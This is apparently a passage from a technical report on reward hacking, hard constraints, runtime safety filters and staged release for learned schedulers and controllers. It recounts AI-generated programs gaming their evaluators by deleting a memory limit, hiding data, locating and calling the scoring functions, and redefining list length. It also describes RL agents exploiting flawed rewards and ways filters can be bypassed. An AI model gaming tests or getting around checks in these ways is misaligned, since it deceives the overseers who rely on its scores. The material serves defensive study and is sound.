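The theorem shows only that there is a pair of policies for which the proxy scores the worse one higher. It doesn't show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the loss would be large. A weight of 0.699 in place of 0.7 could make a proxy hackable, even though the difference would be too small to matter in a factory. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation.

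The result shows why the range of permitted behaviour matters. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has some non-trivial unhackable pair of proxy and true objectives, though a particular organisation's proxy may not belong to one. A factory that uses only five fixed dispatching rules can run all five and check whether its proxy ranks them as its managers would. Nobody can do that for every policy a neural network could represent. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not solve the problem, because the theorem still applies to them.

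A later definition is closer to what an operator would ask. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) start from a reference policy, which could be the controller already in use. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy:

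J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

Under this definition, the mistyped weight matters only if the resulting controller leaves the factory worse off than its old rules did. However, the definition concerns the policy that scores highest on the proxy, and training rarely produces that policy. A proxy could therefore pass this test while a partly trained controller still did harm.

### Four routes to a false score

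The clearest cases in scheduling come from automated search over program code. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to write algorithms for ten problems in computer systems, including job scheduling, load balancing and data transfer. The search worked much like AlphaEvolve's, and a simulator usually scored the programs. Runs typically took a few hours and cost no more than $30. The method often worked well, and on one task it produced a load balancer that ran 13 times faster than a leading laboratory's own and spread the load just as evenly. But some programs scored highly without doing the task they were written for.

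One way controllers exploit an objective is by neglecting a goal that it omits. The load-balancing task involved language models made up of many sub-networks, called experts, spread over graphics processors (GPUs). The scheduler decides how many copies of each expert to run and where to put them, and the evaluator rewarded an even load. One program achieved high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers had assumed that a load balancer would keep all the experts available, and the evaluator did not check this. They then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

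A flawed metric, by contrast, refers to the right goal but measures it badly. The managers knew that completion times matter, but they averaged them over finished jobs only, which left out the worst cases.

An error in the simulator can also create false scores. In a task called Cloudcast, the program plans how to send data across several cloud providers as cheaply as possible. Cheng and colleagues found a program that cut the apparent cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. The simulator counted this as a saving, although a real customer would have received an incomplete copy. The size of the saving was a clue to the error, because the search never produced a genuine improvement on the published human design.

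The remaining way is to interfere with the evaluation. In a task that assigned AI models to GPUs, a program deleted the variable that held the memory limit. It also caught the resulting error, which should have caused a crash, and kept running without the limit. In another task, involving teams of cooperating AI programs, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and scored highly without doing all the work.

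The routes need different repairs. Adding "every expert needs a copy" to the objective fixes an omission, but no addition to the objective will help if a program can delete the limit that enforces it. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often each kind of exploit occurred, so engineers can use their cases to decide what to look for but not to estimate how common it is.

### A program that looked for its own evaluator

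A different team later found another exploit in the same data-transfer task. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, were studying how the first few candidates affect the rest of an automated search. The score for a transfer plan was

score = 1 / (1 + cost)

where the cost in dollars covers moving the data and renting the machines. The best genuine programs reached about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of about $99. A few programs did much better, so the researchers read the code.

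One controller, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained no real planning method. While running, it searched the call stack (the list of functions active at that moment) for names connected with simulation and evaluation. If it found the scoring functions, it would use them to try out different plans and submit the one with the best score.

The submitted plan might really have been efficient for the test data, but the program depended on an evaluator that would not be there in normal use. A company that deployed it would have had a program that could pass the test but could not schedule real work.

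Sakarvadia and colleagues report that such programs typically scored above 0.015, which means a cost below about $66, so they discarded every program above that score. This was reasonable in a study of search methods, where a few false records could distort the comparison. It would be a poor rule for choosing a production scheduler, because it would discard a genuine breakthrough above the threshold and keep any exploit below it.

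Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe reward hacking as a frequent failure in experiments with AlphaEvolve. They followed 11 professional mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One mathematician recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". In one case, the generated program defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

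In this case, AlphaEvolve could exploit the evaluator without editing it, because the evaluator has to handle whatever the program returns. For example, an evaluator might check that a schedule covers 100 jobs by reading the length of the job list. If the program returns a list that defines its own length, the evaluator could read 100 when the list holds only 40. Locking the evaluator's code therefore doesn't prevent exploits through the data it receives. An evaluator is safer if it first converts the answer to a plain format and then recomputes every quantity itself.

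AlphaEvolve's interface includes a separate AI program that looks for known kinds of exploit before an experiment starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found it useful, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. The mathematicians made progress by running short experiments, finding flaws in the objective, and starting again. Their problems came from pure mathematics, where a person can often check a construction exactly. An engineer who evolves a scheduler has a harder task, because even a sound evaluator only approximates next month's workload.

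### Do stronger optimisers exploit more?

If exploits come from searching hard, a more capable controller might be more dangerous than a weak one with the same objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards across four simulations: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each flawed reward, with the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored the results on the true reward.

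One of the traffic tasks resembles a scheduling problem. Cars on a ramp wait to join a busy highway, and the learned controller sets the acceleration of some of them. The true goal includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that they never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't slow down, but it left the people on the ramp stuck.

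A hypothetical example shows why the objective rewards this. If nineteen cars travel at 30 metres per second and one stands still, their average speed is 28.5. If all twenty slow to 27 so that the last one can join, the average falls to 27. Like the long job in the queue, the stopped car counts only once in the average, however long it waits, and letting it in would slow all the others.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, because the controller switched to a different strategy once its network passed a certain size. A team that had watched performance improve through several upgrades would have had little warning. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so a strong correlation across ordinary behaviour did not guarantee that the true reward would keep rising with the proxy.

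The kind of flaw seems to have mattered. Pan and colleagues distinguish proxies that give the right goals the wrong weights from proxies that measure something else or cover too small an area. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for only one of the four misweighted proxies, but for four of the five others. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but an organisation with limited time should probably worry less about whether a weight should be 0.5 or 0.6 than about whether average speed is the right thing to measure.

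The proportion of failures is weak evidence about real projects, because Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves. Greater capability sometimes helped. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks flew more skilfully and earned more points in the ordinary game. Some networks, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, which let them survive without playing.

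Pan and colleagues defined optimising power as the range of policies that a controller can effectively search. Later work on generated code suggests that a wider range brings more exploits. When Cheng and colleagues let a language model rewrite a whole file instead of editing marked sections, exploits became much more frequent and harder to spot. The deleted memory limit and the missing data both came from whole-file rewrites. Exploits also occurred with recent models in the Gemini and AlphaEvolve cases, but neither team set out to compare weaker and stronger models on the same flawed objective, so it remains uncertain how fast the risk grows with capability.

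Language models can also learn to exploit flawed rules during training. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) simulated real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. Models trained only to raise their score found about 61% of those loopholes without being told to look for them. Methods that searched without further training found at most 54% with the same number of attempts. Other language models ran the simulation and made most of the judgements about whether a strategy matched a known loophole, although people checked samples of both.

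### Staying close to a trusted controller

A common defence is to charge the new controller for behaving differently from one that people already trust. Training then maximises

J_proxy(π) − β × D(π, π_ref)

where D measures how far the new policy π departs from the trusted policy π_ref, and β sets the price of departing. A frequent choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the probabilities that the two policies give to each action move apart. With β at zero the controller is free to pursue the proxy, and with a very large β it copies the old policy.

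The argument for penalising behaviour that departs from a trusted controller's is that people have seen the proxy and the true goal move together in the situations that controller produces. On an ordinary highway, average speed and average commute improve together. But a controller can raise average speed while lengthening the average commute by parking cars on the ramp, which no human driver would do for long. The penalty discourages that strategy even if nobody has thought to forbid it.

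For generated code, Cheng and colleagues similarly recommend confining the model's edits to marked sections and limiting how many lines may change. They compare this with the KL penalties used in reinforcement learning. The memory limit can then go outside the editable section, where no candidate can delete it. But tight limits exclude good ideas that need a different structure. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that the model has no reason to touch.

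Even when the search limits the size of each edit, many small edits can produce a program very different from the one people trusted. This happens because the search compares each program with its parent, which is itself a modified version of an earlier one. If the aim is to stay near trusted behaviour, engineers also need to compare the final program with the original.

A measure of how far the learned controller departs from a trusted scheduler can be as misleading as the original proxy. In the queue, a trusted scheduler would spend ten minutes of a 1,440-minute day running the long job, or about 0.7% of the machine's time. A rule that let the learned controller reallocate up to 1% of machine time would therefore let it never run the long job, leaving the job's owner with nothing. A better measure here would compare how long each job waits under the two schedulers.

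So far, these methods appear to reduce gaming without ending it. Liu and colleagues found that stronger penalties and restraints on training slowed the discovery of loopholes but did not suppress it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead uses feedback to correct the proxy itself. It proves that the corrected reward is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, so the best policy for that reward does at least as well as the reference policy. The guarantee is useful where the theorem's assumptions hold, but matching the old controller is a modest target for an organisation that wanted a better one.

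### When users respond to the objective

The people a controller serves can also game it once they learn what it rewards. YouTube's recommendations once relied heavily on clicks, which favour a misleading title as much as a good video. The company then moved to watch time, a better proxy because it requires people to keep watching. But Pan and colleagues, citing Stray (2020), report that YouTube came to overemphasise watch time and harmed user satisfaction. People may watch something for an hour and regret it, and a publisher who knows the rule can stretch a short video into a long one.

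Users of computing clusters can also exploit flawed rules. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi et al., 2011) describes a search company that wanted to avoid idle machines, so it gave users dedicated machines only if they could guarantee high utilisation. Some users met this requirement by adding infinite loops to their programs, which kept the processors busy without producing anything.

A learned scheduler could make this worse. If its reward included utilisation, it would get more reward by giving machines to the looping programs, and each round of retraining on its own records would make it more likely to do so. The exploit would come from users rather than from the controller, and the training data would make those users look like the best customers.

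Users can exploit the objective too. Under a policy that runs short jobs first, the owner of a ten-minute job can split it into ten one-minute jobs, so that each piece competes equally with other short jobs and the owner gets served. If the scheduler relies on users' own estimates, the owner can instead claim that the job will take one minute. Forecasts based on past behaviour, like those Google uses for virtual machines, remove the incentive to give false estimates, though users may still learn which kinds of job the model expects to be short.

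Splitting works because the objective counts jobs, so ten small jobs count ten times as much as one large job. Weighting each job by its length would remove that advantage, but it would also remove the scheduler's reason to run short jobs first.

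## How can a controller be kept inside hard limits?

Adjusting a weight in an objective replaces one trade-off with another, but organisations have some requirements they do not want to trade at all. For example, two copies of a payment service must not share a machine, because one failure would then stop both. Such a requirement is a constraint, a limit the controller must respect however much reward it would gain by breaking it. Training alone does not guarantee this, so engineers also put separate checks between the controller and the system it controls.

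### Why a penalty is not a limit

Suppose a scheduler loses 50 points whenever it puts both copies of the payment service on one machine. If doing so would save 60 points elsewhere, the scheduler gets a higher score by putting them together. A controller that maximises reward will incur a penalty whenever the benefit is larger. Engineers can raise the penalty, but to be sure it is high enough they would need to know the largest benefit available in any situation, including situations that never came up in training.

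The penalty also applies only during training. It shapes the network's behaviour, but a frozen network in live use may still respond badly to conditions it did not encounter in training, and the penalty can no longer correct it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) built George, a learned scheduler that places containers (packages of software that can run for months) on a cluster. They compared it with a controller that used the penalty approach, with a reward that combined performance and a weighted penalty for breaking operating rules. When the reward ignored violations, this controller broke the rules far too often. When violations carried 99% of the weight, it placed the containers so badly that they handled fewer requests.

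Penalties suit things an organisation merely wants less of, such as cleaning time in the paint shop. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, but it accepts this use and also that penalties fit more easily into ordinary training software. It objects to using them for requirements that are meant to be non-negotiable.

### A limit with a price that adjusts itself

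Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit separate from the reward. The controller has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect, J_C(π) is its expected total of whatever the organisation wants to limit, and d is the most it will allow. A common way to solve this uses the Lagrangian, which combines the two again:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

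The multiplier λ is never negative, and it acts as a price for each unit of the limited quantity. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

The algorithm raises the penalty weight when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy stays below. The step size η sets how fast the weight changes. Engineers therefore state the limit, and the algorithm searches for the weight.

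In the paint shop, keeping yellow loaded makes a red part 20 minutes late, while changing colour takes 12 minutes of cleaning. Suppose this choice comes up many times and the managers allow an average lateness of 10 minutes. With a weight of 0.5 minutes of cleaning per minute of lateness, the controller never changes colour, so the average lateness is 20 minutes. That is 10 minutes over the limit, so a step size of 0.02 raises the weight to 0.7. The controller now always changes colour, no part is late, and the weight falls back to 0.5.

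At the break-even multiplier of 0.6, the controller can change colour half the time, which meets the limit exactly and takes an average of 6 minutes of cleaning per decision. If the managers allowed 11 minutes of lateness, it could change colour 45% of the time and average 5.4 minutes of cleaning. The multiplier therefore also measures how much cleaning time the managers would save by allowing an extra minute of lateness, here 0.6 minutes.

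A workable step size may be easier to find than a workable penalty. In one example in *Position*, 15 of the 20 values tried worked as step sizes and none worked as a fixed penalty, although a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. Li and colleagues' algorithm does not use the multiplier. It first changes the policy to raise the reward, then moves it to the nearest policy whose expected violations are within the budget.

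### What an average can hide

In the paint-shop solution, half the red parts are on time and the other half are 20 minutes late. This meets the 10-minute limit on average, but managers who agreed to "ten minutes" may not have expected that split.

Violations can also be concentrated in time. A service that may break a limit 1% of the time could break it for 36 seconds in every hour or for one whole hour in every hundred, and both count as 1% in the formula. A controller that maximises reward will break the limit when doing so increases its reward most, which is often the busiest hour, when the most people depend on the service.

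An optimiser can use all of such an allowance. In a small test, Li and colleagues gave George 67 containers to place and let it break a rule about which containers could share a machine for up to 6% of them. George broke the rule for four containers, or 5.97%, the most the limit allowed. If all four had belonged to one customer, that customer would have borne the whole violation. An organisation can set a separate limit for each hour and each customer, though this leaves the controller less freedom to improve performance.

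Setting the budget to zero does not turn an average limit into a hard one. Li and colleagues tried this with constrained policy optimisation, an established method, and the controller still broke hard rules throughout the test. It chose actions at random according to learned probabilities, so there was always some chance that it would choose a forbidden one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, concludes that average limits cannot guarantee that each action complies, so an independent mechanism should authorise each one.

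### A maximum wait for the long job

The busy queue, where one-minute jobs arrive every minute and the ten-minute job never runs, needs a hard limit of this sort. If the organisation adds a rule that no job may wait more than 60 minutes to start, the machine must start the ten-minute job within that time, whatever the reward.

Every later short job waits ten minutes longer. If short jobs arrive only every two minutes, the total delay is much smaller, because only ten of them are held up, by 55 minutes in total, before the queue returns to normal.

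The rule cannot create capacity. In the busy queue, each additional long job adds ten minutes to the wait of every later short job. After six long jobs, the short ones wait 60 minutes, and after a seventh, no schedule can keep the limit for everyone. The organisation has to decide beforehand whether it will refuse work, add a machine or let certain jobs be late when that happens.

Enforcing the rule also requires planning ahead. Suppose a machine has two ten-minute jobs waiting, one of which must start by minute 60 and the other by minute 65. If it starts the first at minute 60, it is busy until minute 70 and the second starts five minutes late. To meet both limits, it must start one of the jobs by minute 55, before either is due. A check that only tests whether the next action breaks a rule would let the machine wait past that point.

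### Predicted limits in a cooling plant

Engineers can calculate what an action will do to a simple queue, but in a cooling plant they have to predict it. Luo and colleagues gave their cooling controller 59 limits on actions, which were easier to enforce because a program can check a proposed setting directly. For example, each chiller's temperature setting had to stay between 40 and 52°F. The 24 limits on sensor readings were harder to enforce because later readings also depend on the weather and on demand in the building, and the team found it impossible to guarantee that the readings would stay within them.

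The controller makes a new decision every five minutes:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on actions.
2. An ensemble of ten neural networks predicts how much energy each combination would use. For each limited sensor, it also predicts the highest or lowest reading over the next 15 minutes.
3. The controller discards any combination that comes too close to a limit.
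4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it tries a promising option that the networks disagree about, so that it can learn more.

For an upper limit *u*, a combination survives the third step only if

μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α sets the size of the margin. Luo and colleagues used α = 1. The networks share a design but start from different random values and see the data in different orders, so they should disagree more about unfamiliar situations.

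Suppose the water supply must stay at or below 45°F. If the networks' average prediction for one combination is 44.2°F, with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the two add up to 44.7°F and the controller keeps the combination. If the average for another is 44.6°F, with a standard deviation of 0.6°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the controller discards it, even though the average is within the limit.

The rule fails if the networks all make the same wrong prediction, because σ measures how much their predictions differ, not how wrong they are. Luo and colleagues met a problem that could have caused this. Trane's existing controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so early networks learned to ignore the settings and predict readings from the state of the plant alone. Their predictions fitted the records well but did not change with the settings, so the filter would have kept every combination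 of settings or none. The team gave the networks fewer, more relevant inputs and checked that their predictions responded sensibly to each setting.

The margin is also small. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution and σ were accurate, a combination at the edge would break the limit about 16% of the time. Saving energy favours combinations near the edge, because warmer water takes less energy to produce.

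Faulty sensors can cause a different failure, in which the water is too warm but the reading stays within the limit. At times a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, where the limit applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor showed 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour could have made the water too warm.

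Chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run. If no combination passed the filter, Trane's controller took over. In one of the live trials, the learned controller stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

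Gamble and Gao describe an additional check in Google's data centres. The cloud system discards low-confidence actions and compares the chosen action with limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checks the action it receives against its own limits. This second check can catch a software fault or an outdated limit in the cloud. It gives less protection against a bad sensor if both checks use the same readings. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about safety filters in general and recommends that layers of protection use partly independent evidence.

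Google also confined the controller to a narrow range of operating conditions, even though this meant smaller energy savings. The company reported that the improvement grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, and it planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Starting narrow is sensible because a model's predictions are usually most reliable near conditions already represented in its data. Gamble and Gao do not say how much larger the savings would have been with a wider range.

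### Filters between the policy and the machine

A runtime filter, or shield, checks each proposed action and blocks or changes unsafe ones. The simplest kind for a scheduler is action masking, which removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. Borg similarly lists only the hosts that meet every hard requirement.

Masking can require looking ahead. Suppose two containers are waiting and only one free place is left on a machine with a graphics processor. The first container can run anywhere, but the second needs a graphics processor. Putting the first in that place breaks no rule but leaves nowhere for the second. To avoid this, George uses a solver to check, for each possible machine, whether the other waiting containers could still be placed without breaking a hard rule. The learned policy can choose only from the machines that pass.

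In Li and colleagues' tests on rented Amazon machines, this filter prevented every hard violation, even during training. It added less than 0.3 seconds to each round of placements on 27 machines (about 30% of the total time) and less than 5 seconds on 729 machines (about 20%). The tests used seven applications and identical machines, so they do not show how well the filter would work on a more varied live cluster.

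Another design, projection, replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. If the controller proposes a chiller setting of 38°F and the minimum is 40°F, the filter sends 40°F. This suits continuous settings but makes little sense for choosing a machine, because machines with adjacent numbers aren't necessarily good substitutes. Projection can also break up actions that only work together. For example, a controller might reduce the flow of water and make the water colder to compensate. If the filter raises the temperature but leaves the flow low, the building gets too little cooling. The robot filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a fixed number of steps to search for the nearest safe action and uses a fallback if it finds none.

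The Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, keeps a trusted controller ready beside the new one. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) states a switching rule of this type:

execute the proposed action *a* if V(f(x, a)) ≤ 0; otherwise execute the trusted controller's action

Here *x* is the current state and f(x, a) is the predicted next state. The function V is zero or negative only in states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe. The rule therefore requires the predicted next state to be recoverable, which is stricter than requiring it to be safe.

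The difference matters most when the fallback is slow. Suppose a server room must stay at or below 27°C, its temperature can rise by 0.2 degrees a minute, and the backup chillers need ten minutes to start. The room could warm by two degrees in that time, so the filter must start the chillers by 25°C. If the filter runs only every five minutes, the room could warm by another degree between checks, so the filter should start them at 24°C.

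The proof in that paper covers one fixed backup controller and an approximate model of the system. Engineers need a new proof if they change the backup or if the equipment ages until the model no longer describes it accurately. *Physical AI* adds that a filter needs fresh measurements with justified error bounds, a feasible corrective action, and a fallback for when its calculation fails.

A safe fallback can be hard to define for a scheduler. Stopping a spray cabin may be safe, but if a scheduler stops, every job is left waiting and moves closer to its maximum wait. In the busy queue, no fallback could keep the 60-minute limit after the seventh long job. A fallback could only choose which jobs to delay.

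### HELIOS, a filter around generated code

Ding and Wang (2026), in *HELIOS*, put a filter around schedulers that a language model wrote. Their simulation places 200 services on machines rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some are spot machines, which are much cheaper but which the provider can take back at any time. About 30% of the services are premium and the rest are standard. Every five minutes, a short Python program ranks the places where services could run and proposes moves.

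The rules that Ding and Wang call guardrails work as a runtime filter on the moves a program proposes. A service can go only to a machine with room for its reserved share of processor and memory. Premium services can never go on spot machines. At most 5% of services (ten out of 200) may move in one step. A service must stay where it is for at least 30 minutes before the program can propose moving it, and must wait another 30 after a move. The filter drops or adjusts any proposal that breaks these rules. If the program crashes, the filter treats it as having proposed nothing.

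The resulting safety contract applies to every policy program, even a hostile one. It guarantees that no premium service goes on a spot machine, that the number of moves stays within the budget, that every assignment has enough reserved room, and that the control loop finishes each step. The proof is short because the program only ranks a list from which the filter has already removed forbidden machines, and separate code counts the moves.

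Ding and Wang's proof that each step will finish relies on catching the program's errors, so it does not cover a program that loops forever without raising one. An operator would also need a time limit. The whole contract depends on the program being unable to access the filter's data. This needs testing, because Cheng and colleagues' search produced a program that deleted its own memory limit.

In simulations on workload records not used in the search, the best program's total penalised cost was 45% lower than that of a conventional scheduler using one provider and 9.6% lower than that of a strong heuristic using all three. All the schedulers ran inside the same filter. Ding and Wang then removed the filter and made spot machines disappear more often.

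| Rate at which spot machines disappear | Cost with filter | Premium failures with filter | Cost without filter | Premium failures without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
| 4 times normal | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
| 10 times normal | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

In the first two rows, removing the filter cuts the bill by 70% or more and makes almost no difference to premium services. Ding and Wang observe that, in practice, people use results like these to justify removing such constraints. But at ten times the normal rate, premium services kept losing their machines, and the program, with no limit on moves, kept moving the services around.

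The comparison removed all five rules at once, so it does not show which of them prevented the collapse. It was also a simulation with two runs per setting, and Ding and Wang had to assume how long Microsoft's and Google's spot machines last.

A program can stay within the contract and still perform badly. One candidate followed a plausible rule, moving services away from lightly used machines. Since most machines were lightly used, it made 2,052 moves over the two simulated days, well within the budget of 5,760, and services failed 61% of the time even with the filter running. Ding and Wang could reject this program because its score was very poor, but in live use customers would have experienced the failures before it was rejected.

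### Can the policy change while the filter stays?

If a filter's guarantee holds for any policy, an organisation could approve the filter once and then retrain or replace the policy as often as it liked. In a draft paper of mathematical proofs, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues work out when a guarantee holds for any policy.

They start with a filter that tests proposals one at a time and wrongly approves an unsafe one 5% of the time. If a policy can try again after each rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe proposal gets through is

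1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

after *k* unsafe proposals. That is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. The policy need not be hostile, because ordinary retrying is enough. If the errors all occur together, retrying adds no risk, but an organisation that swaps policies freely cannot count on that.

Wan and colleagues prove that the number to control is the chance that the whole set of approved actions contains at least one unsafe action. The worst possible policy will find that action if it is there, so this chance equals the worst-case risk of executing an unsafe proposal in that step. Over many steps,

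P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α_t is an upper bound on that chance at step *t*, and η covers the possibility that the proof behind the fallback is wrong. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If α_t is 0.01% each time, the daily bound from those terms is already 2.9%.

HELIOS's ban on spot machines passes this test easily. The provider's records show whether a machine is a spot machine, so the approved list for a premium service contains none, and retrying doesn't change that. The cooling filter is weaker. It tests up to 100,000 combinations separately and then picks one of the cheapest, so a margin that is adequate for a typical combination may be too small for the chosen one. The same ten networks make all the predictions, so the errors are related, which should keep the risk well below what it would be if they were independent.

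The policy must also be unable to bypass the filter. Wan and colleagues give the example of a filter that skips its check when the policy reports high confidence. A new policy that always reported high confidence would never be checked.

Sometimes the available measurements cannot support a good filter. Suppose a certain setting is safe if a pump is healthy and unsafe if it is about to fail, and the sensors give similar readings in both cases. Wan and colleagues show that

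α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance of approving an unsafe action when the pump is failing, β is the chance of blocking the setting when the pump is healthy, and δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two cases, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If δ is 0.3 and the operator wants the setting available 95% of the time when the pump is healthy, α must be at least 0.65. No cleverer filter can avoid this. The operator can add a sensor, use only settings that are safe in both cases, or hand over to the fallback.

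A learned filter only approximates an ideal one, so *FAITH* (2026) warns that its proof for an ideal filter does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust a filter's switching threshold according to its recent prediction errors. In simulation, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold. The method limits how often the filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong in the long run, but this soft guarantee does not rule out any particular violation.

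The claim that a filter needs approval only once is therefore strongest for limits that simple code can check against reliable records, such as a machine's type, its remaining capacity or the number of moves. It is much weaker for limits on consequences that somebody has to predict.

Even when the safety guarantee carries over to a new policy, performance may not. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that testing a system without a filter cannot always show how it will behave with one. Two systems can act identically until the filter blocks an action, after which one stops safely and the other proposes another forbidden action. Engineers therefore need to test each new policy with the filter running.

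Organisations can also train the policy with the filter in place, as *FAITH* and *Turning Safety into Competence* do, so that it learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. But the policy may come to rely on the filter. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy and recommends recording proposed actions separately from executed ones.

### The cost of blocking too much

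A filter can prevent every violation by blocking everything, so its safety record means little without a measure of the useful work it allows. In Ray's experiments with language-model agents that use software tools, a strict filter blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter filter blocked 12%, and the share fell only to 24.3%. A scheduler's filter would involve the same trade-off, though the figures would differ. In the cooling example, raising α from 1 to 2 would raise the first combination's figure from 44.7 to 45.2, so the controller would discard it too.

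Large penalties can make a controller too cautious even without overly strict rules. Ding and Wang trained a reinforcement-learning controller on the same problem as their generated programs. As it tried different settings, it caused waves of moves, and the penalties for them outweighed everything else in the reward. The controller learned to avoid spot machines completely and cost $1,575 over three days, compared with $723 for the best generated program.

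The HELIOS results allow a rough estimate of when a filter is worth its cost. In normal conditions, it added about $512 to a three-day bill. Ding and Wang price each five minutes of failed premium service at $5. At ten times the normal rate of disappearance, the unfiltered program would have incurred about $253,000 in such failures over three days. On those figures, the filter pays for itself if one crisis like this happens about every four years. If a failure cost 50 cents instead, the crisis would have to happen about every five months. The case for the filter therefore depends on the price of a failure and the frequency of crises, and an operator can learn little about either from several quiet years.

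An organisation can also reduce the drawbacks of hard limits by using fewer of them. According to Li and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba, conversations with its cloud business showed that only a handful of core services, out of thousands, have all their operating rules guaranteed. The others have a cap on how often the scheduler may break the rules.

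## How is a controller tested before it gets control?

A controller can respect every limit and still perform badly, as one of Ding and Wang's generated schedulers did. Organisations therefore hand over control in steps, a practice known as staged release. Each step brings the controller closer to real operation, and a failure does more harm than it would have at the step before.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Evidence for moving on |
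|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator: the candidate controls a model of the system | Bad strategies, broken rules, behaviour in emergencies | Anything the model leaves out | It beats a well-tuned version of today's controller on workloads that training never used |
| Replay: the simulator runs recorded jobs instead of invented ones | Behaviour under real bursts and mixtures of jobs | How users and equipment would have responded to different decisions | The gain holds in many separate periods, including the worst |
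| Shadow mode: the candidate receives live inputs, but nobody carries out its decisions | Crashes, slow answers, missing data, disagreements with the current controller | The consequences of its decisions | It answers on time for several weeks, and engineers can explain the large disagreements |
| Canary release: the candidate controls a small part of the system | Real consequences on a small scale | Rare failures and effects that need full scale | It stays within limits agreed beforehand and does better than a similar part under the old controller |
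| Full control | Effects at full scale | What the old controller would have done, unless it still runs somewhere | The gain lasts |

### An evaluator that is hard to fool

Most candidates are tested only in a simulator. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, give two reasons for scoring generated programs there. A simulated test can be orders of magnitude faster than one on the real system, and the real system's code is often too long for a language model to work with. Their simulator for spreading an AI model's experts over GPUs is 168 lines long. Another, for ordering database transactions, assumes that every operation takes one unit of time. These simplifications let a search test a hundred programs in a few hours, but the search will favour programs that do well under them.

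The choice of test workloads matters as much as the model. Dongare, Khan and colleagues (2025) examined records from two large GPU clusters in consecutive batches of 256 jobs in *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads*. Hardly any jobs waited in some batches, while in others most did and the delays added up to hundreds of hours. A scheduler tested on quiet batches can look effective even when its decisions make almost no difference. Engineers can avoid this by testing on periods of varying difficulty and reporting the results for each separately.

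They also need held-out traces, which are recordings of real workloads that neither training nor search has used. Cheng and colleagues tested whether variety matters, using a task where a program must finish jobs by a deadline while saving money with spot machines. They report that programs did worse on unseen workloads when the evaluator contained only one pattern of machine availability. In their appendix, the results of a search that used 3% of the training traces looked much like those of a search that used all of them. Both findings could be right if variety matters more than quantity, since a small sample may still contain several patterns, but the appendix is weak support for the advice to use varied traces.

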